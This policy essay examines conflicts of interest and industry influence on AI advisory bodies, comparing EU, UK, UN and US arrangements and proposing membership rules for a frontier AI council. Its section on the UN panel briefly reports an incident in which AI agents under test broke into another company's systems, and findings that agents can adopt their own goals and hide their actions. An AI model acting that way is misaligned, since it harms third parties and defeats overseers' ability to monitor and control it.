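Before the guidelines came out, Metzinger (2019) called them "strongly industry-dominated" in slides for a European Parliament event on 19 March and noted that no non-negotiable red lines remained. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström backed his account. But Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, mentions that he had worked with Metzinger on text that the group didn't use, so both men were criticising a process that had left out their own work.

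Some details complicate the account of industry opposing ethics. Metzinger's drafting partner worked for a company, and Metzinger said that some of the people who wanted softer language did not. He also told AlgorithmWatch, in *No red lines*, that the resulting document was the best and most substantial on the subject anywhere. Access Now, a digital rights group with a seat, agreed that industry had dominated and said it had pushed for red lines itself. It too takes money from technology companies, and its analyst Daniel Leufer said it was "not an anti-tech lobby either."

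The group's next report counters Metzinger's criticism better than anything its members said. Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* describes the group's policy recommendations of June 2019, which called for governing AI according to risk and banning the scoring of individuals on a mass scale. The same 52 people, with the same share of industry, had endorsed one of Metzinger's red lines less than three months after dropping the phrase "red lines". One possible reason is that European companies could give up state scoring of citizens fairly easily, whereas a ban on AI that people can't understand might have covered products they were already selling.

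### From the guidelines to the AI Act

The preamble to the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, refers to the group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Several, such as human oversight, robustness and transparency, reappear in the Act as legal duties for high-risk systems. The Act also bans social scoring by both companies and governments. It excludes military systems, so it does not regulate autonomous weapons. It addresses Metzinger's third red line only through the much weaker duty of human oversight.

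It is hard to judge how much of this came from the expert group, because a German government commission on data ethics also proposed a scheme with levels of risk in 2019, and the European Parliament fought for several of the bans. In April 2020 Metzinger and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, both members of the group, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had ignored the experts in its White Paper on AI, the step before the bill.

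Industry members probably softened the guidelines, but the EU later passed a stricter law than the guidelines had recommended. The advisers' text went through the Commission, the Parliament and 27 governments, all of which could restore what the group had removed. Advice that a single minister or president can adopt by signing it does not go through this further review.

### Two bodies under the AI Act

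The Act creates a scientific panel to give scientific advice and an advisory forum to represent interests. The expert group had combined these two roles.

The AI Act's scientific panel can have up to 60 members, each of whom must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models. Members must also make a public declaration of interests, and the Commission's AI Office must manage any remaining conflicts. The panel can send the office a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses a risk across the EU. Developers therefore have a strong reason to want sympathetic members on the panel, so the strict independence rule makes sense.

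The advisory forum is meant to include companies. The Commission must balance commercial and non-commercial members and, among the companies, small and large firms. The European wording leaves much open to dispute, but it is more specific than FACA's, and a judge could at least count the seats each group holds.

An engineer at a French AI developer who wants to advise on model testing can't join the scientific panel, but her employer could apply for a seat on the forum, where everyone would know whose interests she represented. A professor whose doctoral students are funded by a Google grant is a harder case, because he doesn't work for Google but someone still has to decide whether he is independent of it. The public declaration at least lets outsiders dispute that decision.

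### Ian Hogarth and Matt Clifford

Britain has no general law like FACA. It relies mostly on codes of conduct and on terms the government agrees with each adviser, so two investors advising on the same technology could have very different conditions.

In June 2023, the British government chose Ian Hogarth, who had invested his own money in dozens of AI start-ups, to lead its new £100 million taskforce on frontier AI. He had just published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slowdown in the race to build very powerful AI. As a condition of the job, he agreed to give up his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, or that make safety tools for them. He kept his role at Plural, a venture capital firm. David Sacks later did something similar in Washington, selling his stakes in the largest model developers.

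Matt Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in people who want to start technology companies. In 2024 the new Labour government asked him to write a plan for AI, but did not make him sell his technology investments first. He published the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, with 50 recommendations, in January 2025. He then became the prime minister's adviser on carrying out the plan, and left in the summer of 2025.

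The contrast is partly fair, because Hogarth's team was going to test particular companies' models, and owning shares in one of them would have been an obvious problem. Clifford was writing about computing power, data, skills and planning rules, which affect thousands of firms. American law makes a similar distinction between particular matters and broad policy, and it has the same weakness, as the dispute over Sacks's start-up investments showed.

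The government acted quickly in both cases. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and large developers have voluntarily let it test models before release. The government said it would take forward all 50 of Clifford's recommendations. These included expanding the public computing power available to researchers at least twentyfold by 2030 and creating "growth zones" where data centres could get planning permission faster.

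Clifford's copyright recommendation, which had the clearest losers, has met the most difficulty. He wanted the rules on training data to be at least as competitive as the EU's, which would help companies that train models and could cost writers and musicians money. Ministers were already consulting on a change of this kind before the plan came out, and they backed away from their preferred version after a long campaign by artists. As with the AI Act, the people who stood to lose got a hearing from politicians after the adviser had finished his work.

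### The United Nations panel

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who advised Hogarth's taskforce, now co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel assesses research on the opportunities and risks of non-military AI. Its reports are meant to inform policymakers without recommending policies, so its influence cannot be measured by counting how many recommendations governments adopt.

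More than 2,600 people answered an open call for the 40 seats on the United Nations' artificial intelligence panel, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The secretary-general proposed a list of members, and the General Assembly approved it in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against it and considered the panel an overreach by the UN. Ukraine abstained. Its delegate saw a possible conflict of interest in the Russian member's post at a leading state-owned bank, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

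Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists their employers as Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. It also lists an executive at the Russian bank Sberbank, a co-founder of the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing and the head of the company CoastGIS. These seven members hold 18% of the seats. Industry's share rises to 25% if it includes three academics on the list who also founded or co-founded AI businesses.

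This is a much smaller share than on the other bodies in this section that mix scientists and executives. But the UN also hears from companies in other ways. In July 2026, as the panel published its first report, the UN and its telecommunications agency were setting up a separate commission on AI. Common Dreams reported that the commission's members included Marc Benioff of Salesforce as co-chair, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Andy Jassy of Amazon, who had sat on NSCAI.

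### What panel members must disclose

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the panel's rule on interests in one paragraph. Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and members must continue to do so. The paragraph does not require anyone to publish the disclosures, or members to recuse themselves from a subject or sell assets.

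During negotiations, diplomats made the duty to disclose conflicts of interest firmer and probably a little narrower. A June draft from the United Nations (2025) only "encourages" disclosure, but it covers "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The July draft from the United Nations (2025) "requires" disclosure but omits those three adjectives.

Members also promise not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the UN's general conduct rules for its experts apply to them. But the resolution did not settle how the panel would adopt its procedures. The Council on Foreign Relations contrasts this with the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, where governments approved rules that cover conflicts of interest. Before the panel first met, Britain's delegate urged its members to agree on procedures and publish them.

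In July 2026 five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the UN Scientific Panel on AI hadn't shown it was independent (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). They pointed out that the panel's first report named its donors but not the amounts or conditions, and that nobody had published members' individual declarations. They added that this was "not evidence of capture". They wanted the UN to put the declarations in a searchable database like the European Medicines Agency's, and to have a standing committee decide on recusals.

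The article disclosed that Virginia Dignum, who had also been on the EU expert group, had served on the UN body that proposed the panel. Its publisher disclosed grants from one of the panel's donors. None of this discredits the argument, and readers can judge for themselves because the disclosures are printed under the article.

### Links to funders of OpenAI and Anthropic

*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 25 September 2026 that the UN's AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it was assessing. Four days earlier, the panel had published its first short brief, on an incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

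Public documents confirm that there are such ties, though they differ a great deal in strength.

One link between the panel and the AI industry is through its funding. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) thanks four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the eBay founder's philanthropy. In April 2024, Omidyar Network (2024) announced that it had bought shares in Anthropic alongside two other foundations. It invested $1.5 million, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*.

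Omidyar bought the shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, so the money went to FTX's creditors and Anthropic received none of it. The purchase did give Omidyar an interest in Anthropic's success, and the shares would be worth many times what it paid if it has kept them. The General Assembly's resolution allows private donations as long as they are disclosed, and this donation was.

Another tie is the financing of Bengio's non-profit laboratory, LawZero, which started in 2025 with about $30 million in donations. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) names the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt's science charity among the donors, and Zeff (2025), in *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero, a nonprofit AI safety lab*, adds Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*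 describes Tallinn as an early investor in Anthropic. Schmidt invested in Anthropic's first large funding round, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.

It is less obvious how these donors would influence the panel. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, and both he and Bengio have warned for years about losing control of AI. If their money affects the panel at all, it may lead the panel to favour the study of catastrophic risk, which could hurt OpenAI's reputation and help LawZero's fundraising.

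The strongest industry ties are also the easiest to find. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse runs a laboratory for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, and Joëlle Barral works at Google DeepMind, whose parent company had put at least $2.5 billion into Anthropic by 2024. The UN's website lists both jobs. Omidyar's $1.5 million is tiny by comparison. An American special government employee who worked for Microsoft would probably have needed a waiver before helping to write about an incident at OpenAI. The UN's resolution doesn't require one, and the public can't tell who drafted which parts.

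In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the United Nations panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been "overlooked" and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. These findings do not appear to favour OpenAI. But in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treated the incident mainly as a failure to align a model, and so overlooked the company's failure and the familiar remedy of corporate liability.

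The critics have a point about emphasis, although the panel did discuss incident reporting and outside scrutiny. One would also expect a technical framing from a panel with so many computer scientists, regardless of who funded their laboratories. In July the same critics had noticed that the report's priorities matched the research of the panel's most prominent members, whose integrity they did not doubt. Publishing every member's shareholdings would not reveal this kind of shared outlook.

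The UN says that having members disclose their interests and serve in a personal capacity helps to keep the panel impartial. Admitting that members have conflicts of interest is consistent with this, since a disclosure rule is useful only if some do, and it does not show that the conflicts affected the findings. But the disclosures are confidential, so only the officials who receive them know what they contain, and everyone else has to piece together members' interests from press releases.

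### The three systems and the American bodies

| Body or adviser | Industry share | Are declarations of interests public? | Must members give up holdings or jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI | At least 6 of 15 | No | No |
| PCAST, 2026 | 12 of 13 | Not usually | No |
| National AI Advisory Committee, 2022 | 13 of 27 | Not usually | No |
| EU expert group | About half | No, the Commission refused | No |
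| EU scientific panel | None from AI providers | Yes, by law | Yes, any that tie them to an AI provider |
| EU advisory forum | Balanced with non-commercial members | Members sit openly for their organisations | No |
| Ian Hogarth, Britain | An investor | Decided case by case | Yes, in foundation model companies |
| Matt Clifford, Britain | An investor | Decided case by case | No |
| UN scientific panel | 7 to 10 of 40 | No | No |

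The American rules are stronger than the UN resolution in at least one respect, since the resolution has nothing comparable to the US criminal conflict-of-interest statute. But the American bodies stand out for how many seats industry can hold.

Executives and investors hold 92% of the seats on PCAST and at most a quarter of those on the UN panel. Conflict-of-interest rules explain little of this difference, since neither body excludes company employees, requires members to sell shares or routinely publishes declarations of interest. The two bodies differ much more in how they appoint members. A president chose PCAST's members himself, to promote American competitiveness. The UN held an open call with published criteria, allowed no more than two members from any one employer or country, and put the list to a vote of governments, many of which have no large AI company to protect.

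## Safeguards for advice on frontier AI

The UN could keep industry's share of its AI panel to a quarter or less partly because the panel summarises published research. A council on frontier AI would find it harder to limit industry's share, since much of the information it needs is unpublished. Often only the developer knows how a new model behaved during training and what its own testers found.

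Many of the people who could explain frontier AI own shares they can't easily sell. A researcher who leaves a private AI company may need its permission to sell, or have to wait until it arranges a sale, whereas a cardiologist who owns shares in a listed drug company can sell them within a day.

Research groups outside the AI developers depend heavily on donations, and some of their donors own shares in those developers. Patient groups have a similar problem. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* cites estimates that 68% of patient advocacy organisations take money from drug, device and biotechnology companies, and that 12% get more than half their funding from industry. The FDA has mostly looked for direct payments to committee members and has paid much less attention to these indirect ties.

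Secrecy adds to the difficulty because outsiders can't observe closed sessions on how a model could be misused. Frontier AI also changes within months. Choosing members of the federal vaccine committee used to take about two years, and if an AI council took that long, its members would start work with expertise in obsolete models.

### Publishing what members own

Publishing members' interests requires very few resources and excludes nobody from serving. It lets outsiders compare what a member owns with what she recommends, which they could not do for Eric Schmidt because his disclosure form was withheld. Before each meeting, the FDA already posts the type and size of any interest for which it has granted an adviser a waiver, along with its reasons, according to its *Fiscal Year 2024's Advisory Committee Vacancies and Public Disclosures*.

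But disclosure can make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of the coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each volunteer got a suggestion from an adviser who had looked at the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and they suggested about $16 on average. Others earned more if the guess was high, and they suggested about $20 when the volunteers didn't know about this incentive and about $24 when the volunteers did. Volunteers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than those who didn't know.

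The researchers suggest that people who have disclosed a conflict of interest feel freer to exaggerate, and may also exaggerate because they expect others to discount their advice. Both seem possible on a commission. For example, a chip executive who has declared her shares may feel she can now argue for chip subsidies with a clear conscience.

A commission has some safeguards that the experiment lacked, since other experts can contradict a member and readers have months to check what she wrote. In later experiments, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who had to disclose conflicts of interest tended to avoid them when they could, and then gave better advice. So disclosure probably works better before appointment, while a candidate can still sell her shares or turn down a consulting job, than at the start of a meeting.

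### Selling shares and staying out of the market

Advisers can remove a financial interest by selling their shares, as Ian Hogarth did with his holdings in foundation model companies before he led Britain's AI taskforce. No study has measured how much such sales improve advice on AI, but they remove one reason to doubt the advice.

Selling shares to avoid a conflict of interest can be expensive for advisers. Federal officials who must sell can often postpone the capital gains tax, but the tax code excludes special government employees from this relief. An adviser whose $5 million of shares originally cost her almost nothing could owe about $1.2 million in federal tax to take a part-time job that may be unpaid. Congress could extend the relief to advisers, and the cost seems small compared with the benefit of recruiting people who understand frontier AI and no longer hold the conflicting shares.

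A blind trust only partly removes an adviser's conflict of interest. She knows what she put into the trust, so federal rules treat the original shares as her financial interest until the trustee sells them or they become nearly worthless. If the shares are in a private company and the trustee can't find a buyer, she knows she still owns them. She could instead promise to give any gain to charity, which would remove most of the financial motive, though she might still want her old colleagues to succeed.

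A ban on new AI investments during service is easier to defend. Most academics would lose nothing under it, and it would have stopped Schmidt from buying into AI start-ups while he chaired NSCAI, provided it covered funds he controlled as well as his own account.

Extending the ban for a year or two after service would stop members from using what they had learned about the government's plans. It would also discourage professional investors, and any professor who hopes to start a company, from serving. A narrower ban could cover only companies that the council's recommendations would directly affect, but that test is vague for a council on AI, whose recommendations might affect almost any technology company.

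### The FDA's limit on waivers

A cap on the number of members with conflicts of interest might leave governments without enough qualified people. The FDA's experience is a rough test of this. According to an FDA summary, a law that took effect in October 2007 let the agency grant conflict-of-interest waivers only when a committee needed the person's expertise, and limited how many it could grant each year. The limit became stricter over time until Congress removed it, effective October 2012.

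Most of the figures below come from the FDA's annual reports. Alex Philippidis, a biotechnology journalist, reported the 2011 vacancy rate, and the Pink Sheet's *CDER Advisory Panel Vacancies Remain High As Overall FDA Rates Improve* gives the 2013 rate.

| End of fiscal year | Limit on waivers? | Seats vacant | Meeting participants with waivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Yes | 35% | 47 of 781 |
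| 2011 | Yes | 19% | 1% or less |
| 2013 | No | 14% | 1% or less |
| 2014 | No | 15% | 3 of 1,115 |
| 2016 | No | 11% | 8 of 1,049 |
| 2024 | No | 28% | 12 of 449 |

Only the early vacancy figures seem to support the critics of the limit. The number of empty seats rose from 168 to 210 in the limit's first year, according to the FDA's *Annual Report on the Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Vacancies* (2009). But the vacancy rate then fell from 25% in January 2011 to 19% that October, while the limit was still getting stricter. By 2024, twelve years after the limit ended, vacancies were at their highest in years.

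The limit had also stopped mattering well before Congress removed it. For 2012 it was 12.78% of participants according to Philippidis, or 11.5% according to Policy & Medicine's *FDA User Fee Acts* (2012), both far above the 1% or less that the FDA (2017) reported for every year since 2009. FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg told a House subcommittee in February 2012 that the agency was no longer "bumping up against our cap." Congress removed the limit anyway, partly because of concern about vacancies.

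Conflicts of interest are a fairly minor reason for people not to serve. In 2024 the FDA contacted 762 people about its meetings. Of these, 49 did not serve because of a possible conflict and 264 for other reasons. These numbers may understate how often conflicts keep people from serving, since staff had little reason to contact people with obvious conflicts. The FDA's *Advisory Committee Research, Reports, and Announcements* page links to reports that the agency has corrected, so small differences between years mean little.

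The limit therefore probably did not cause lasting vacancies, but a full committee can still lack the right expertise. Drug industry speakers complained in 2012 that some panels did, particularly on rare diseases. Cooper and Golec's finding that members' average expertise dropped after the 2007 law supports their complaint. Frontier AI may present the same difficulty as rare diseases, because so few people have worked on it directly.

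In December 2011, the head of France's medicines agency refused to publish a working group's advice on antibiotics because several members had ties to drug companies. Almost 40 experts resigned and the new guidance was delayed, according to *New drug regulations in France*. Checking the members' interests before they started work would have avoided much of this.

A cap's definition of a conflict matters as much as the number of conflicted members it allows. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, once complained that the FDA's definition had become so broad that "virtually no advisory committee member is untouched." The agency had to consider waivers at almost every meeting, which made the system look compromised. A cap might exclude most academics who test developers' models if free access to them counted as a conflict.

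The European Medicines Agency separates direct interests, such as shares or consulting work, from indirect ones, such as a grant to the expert's university. In 2021, 16% of its main committee's members and 20% of its experts reported an interest of either kind, according to *Requesting conflicts of interest declarations from the European Medicines Agency*. An AI council could strictly limit direct interests but only require members to publish indirect ones.

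### Companies as witnesses

A council can hear from companies without giving them seats. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, has worked this way for about two decades. It brings a working group of scientists to Lyon for about a week to judge whether a chemical or other agent can cause cancer. The group's members write the assessment and vote on it, and they are not supposed to have conflicts of interest. A scientist with essential knowledge but a conflict of interest can attend as an "invited specialist," who answers questions but does not vote or draft the text on cancer data. Companies can send observers, who also do not draft or vote.

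The rules apply to industry's critics too. When the agency assessed the weedkiller glyphosate in 2015, Christopher Portier could attend only as an invited specialist because he worked part-time for an environmental group. Monsanto, which sold glyphosate, had an observer there. The working group concluded that glyphosate was probably carcinogenic. Monsanto attacked that conclusion for years, and the US Environmental Protection Agency also disagreed with it. Keeping people with conflicts of interest from voting makes the argument more about evidence, even though it doesn't settle it.

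Congress gave the tobacco industry seats but no votes on the FDA's tobacco committee. The committee has nine voting members, seven of them from health care, according to Walters. Two representatives of manufacturers and one of growers attend without a vote. The committee would be an odd model for AI in one respect, because researchers could establish whether smoking was dangerous without help from cigarette companies.

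The cancer agency relies on evidence that is already public, whereas a council on frontier AI would need developers to share their own evidence. A company that has lost its seat may cooperate less. Congress could give the council power to demand documents, or the government could make cooperation a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. Without such a measure, the council would receive only the information companies chose to share.

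Witnesses also need to disclose their interests. Arnold Ventures' *FDA and the Federal Advisory Committee Act* cites a study of one FDA committee that found a quarter of the public speakers had conflicts of interest, and about a fifth of those conflicts went undisclosed. A witness on AI policy who describes herself as a start-up founder may get most of her revenue from one large AI developer.

A council can also check a company's advice by hearing from its rivals. It could send every developer the same written questions, such as how long a safety test takes. If four companies answer two days and the fifth answers three months, the council knows whom to question further. Rivals also have good reason to expose a proposal that would help only one of them, but they are much less useful when they share interests, as they often did on NSCAI. None of them is likely to suggest, for example, that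 developers should pay more when their models cause harm.

### Staff, dissents and replies

Whoever writes a commission's first draft decides what its members argue about. Independent staff can look for evidence that no company has offered, and can ask whether, after ten years, renting computing power would still be cheaper than owning it. FDA employees write the agency's guidelines on how companies should test drugs, which keeps outside experts with conflicts of interest from writing them. Industry can still have some influence, because FDA staff also meet companies and some later work for them.

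The main cost is pay. Ten specialists at $300,000 each, a modest salary by the standards of frontier developers, would cost $3 million a year. That is cheap compared with the spending a council might recommend, but more than most advisory bodies can afford. Borrowing staff from the developers would save money, but the council would then depend on the industry for its expertise.

Published dissents would help readers see disagreements that a consensus report leaves out. The commission that Congress set up to study the 2008 financial crisis published a majority report and two dissents in 2011. Readers could see where members disagreed, but also that they had split along party lines, which made the report easier to ignore. For this reason, a commission that wants influence will usually prefer a unanimous report. NSCAI's report was unanimous, so readers can't tell which members, if any, wanted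 a chapter on liability.

An AI council could ask for short dissents on particular recommendations, so that a member who disagrees with one paragraph doesn't have to reject the whole report. Dissents won't correct for an assumption that all the members share, because none of them would object to it.

Governments can also be required to respond to advisory reports, to keep officials from adopting the convenient parts without mentioning the rest. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 requires the government to respond to its climate advisers' annual progress reports. Ministers must also publish their reasons if they set an emissions limit different from the one the advisers recommended. FACA requires a reply only to presidential committees.

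Officials can satisfy such a duty with a few empty sentences. The duty also makes any council more influential, including one that industry dominates, so it is a good idea only if the council is already reasonably independent.

### Proposals to change the law

The House passed amendments to tighten FACA in 2008, but they failed in the Senate, as Stade describes. Later versions have also failed to become law. These bills would have opened subcommittees to the public and required agencies to appoint members without regard to their politics. Outsiders who regularly took part in meetings would also have counted as members, even without a vote. That last change would close the gap left by the ruling on Dick Cheney's energy task force, and could bring the White House AI task force under FACA if company executives regularly took part in its work.

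The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, was more cautious. In 2011 it warned that some of FACA's procedures discouraged agencies from using committees or led them to work around the law. It wanted Congress to keep the exemption for subcommittees unless members could still do preparatory work, such as drafting, in private.

Its other recommendations would make advice on AI easier to check:

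- Agencies should stop misusing the "representative" label, a problem GAO had found in 2004.
- Agencies should post conflict-of-interest waivers online without waiting for someone to ask.
- Charters should name the kinds of balance that matter most for the committee's task.
- Agencies should invite nominations for new committees, and webcast or record open meetings unless the cost is prohibitive.

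Agencies could adopt nearly all of these recommendations without a new law. The recommendation about charters might help most, because a specific charter is easier to enforce in court, though agencies may resist it for the same reason. None of the recommendations would limit how many executives sit on a committee.

Congress can set the membership rules when it creates a committee. Stuessy and Marchsteiner list statutes that specify who must be on a committee, who chooses the chair and when the committee must report. A 2023 House bill for a national AI commission, which did not pass, would have divided 20 seats equally between the parties' appointees and required members from civil society, industry and government.

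California went further in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, which provides for a 14-member consortium to plan a public computing cluster. The law reserves four seats for universities and national laboratories, three for labour organisations, three for ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups, and four for experts in technology and AI. It reserves none for companies, though one of the experts could work for a developer. The consortium deals with computing power, not the dangers of frontier models, but its membership rules are specific enough that anyone can check whether the state has followed them.

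### Experts inside government

A government that employed enough experts would depend less on outside advisers. The US has a small testing centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which until recently was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its staff can test a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's test results.

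The centre is struggling, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has also stopped publishing its findings on the safety of particular AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

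Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently begun reporting informally to the White House. Critics fear that White House officials could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, since a better-funded centre could still find it hard to publish an inconvenient result.

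Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Kratsios also co-chairs PCAST, which is writing a report on AI risk. He would be responsible for both the centre's tests and PCAST's advice, even if they contradicted each other.

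In-house staff don't need waivers for their AI shares, because full-time officials can be required to sell them. But they depend on politicians for their budget and their jobs, and some may hope to work for a developer later. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one large developer doesn't see it as a threat. OpenAI may want competent testing, or it may prefer one federal tester to fifty states with their own rules.

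A testing centre would be most useful to an outside council if the two could check each other. The law could give the centre's director a fixed term and require the centre to publish its results on a schedule, with secret details removed. The council could then ask about any missing results.

### A council of fifteen

Suppose Congress creates a 15-member council on frontier AI risk, and an official draws up this shortlist:

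- Three heads of safety at different AI developers, who all own shares in their employers
- An executive who owns shares in the chip maker she works for
- A venture capitalist with stakes in AI start-ups
- A researcher who left a developer last year and has $4 million of its shares, which she can't yet sell
- Two professors of machine learning, one of whom pays his students with a developer's grant
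- The heads of two non-profit testing groups that rely on a donor with shares in a developer
- A specialist in biological weapons and another in cybersecurity
- A retired aviation regulator, a hospital's safety director and an official from a nurses' union

Each rule would remove different people:

| Rule | Who would leave | What the council would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Publish all interests | Nobody, unless someone prefers privacy | Very little |
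| No employees of AI developers or chip makers | The heads of safety and the chip executive | Knowledge of unreleased models and chip production |
| No shares in AI companies | Up to six: the same four people, the venture capitalist and the former researcher | Also, recent experience of a developer from someone who no longer works there |
| At most three members with such shares | Three of those six | It depends on whom the official keeps |
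| No money from AI companies or their shareholders | One professor and both testers | All experience of testing models from outside |
| No AI investments for two years after service | Probably the venture capitalist | Knowledge of start-ups |

Applying all the rules would leave six people, only one of them an expert in machine learning. They could write a sensible chapter on hospitals, but a developer could mislead them about almost anything that happens during model training.

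A better design would assign roles according to each person's ties. The heads of safety, the chip executive and the venture capitalist would appear as witnesses. The former researcher would be a non-voting specialist, like those at the cancer agency, until she could sell her shares. The professor with the grant and the two testers would keep their seats and publicly disclose their funding. Their ties are real, but the council needs some members who have tested a frontier model.

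That leaves nine members and six empty seats. Two could go to machine learning researchers who once worked for developers and have sold their shares, and one to an engineer from the government's testing centre. The others could go to an economist, a liability lawyer, and someone who has argued publicly that people exaggerate the extreme risks of AI. Without that last member, a panel of people whose jobs focus on the dangers of AI could all share the same outlook.

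Members should be barred from buying AI shares while they serve, and a third of them should be replaced each year to keep the council's knowledge current. The council would need its own staff and some members with security clearances. Even then, it might have no voting member who had seen the newest unreleased model. In that case, it would have to rely on the testing centre's results, the developers' written answers, and the former researcher's judgment about which answers sounded wrong.
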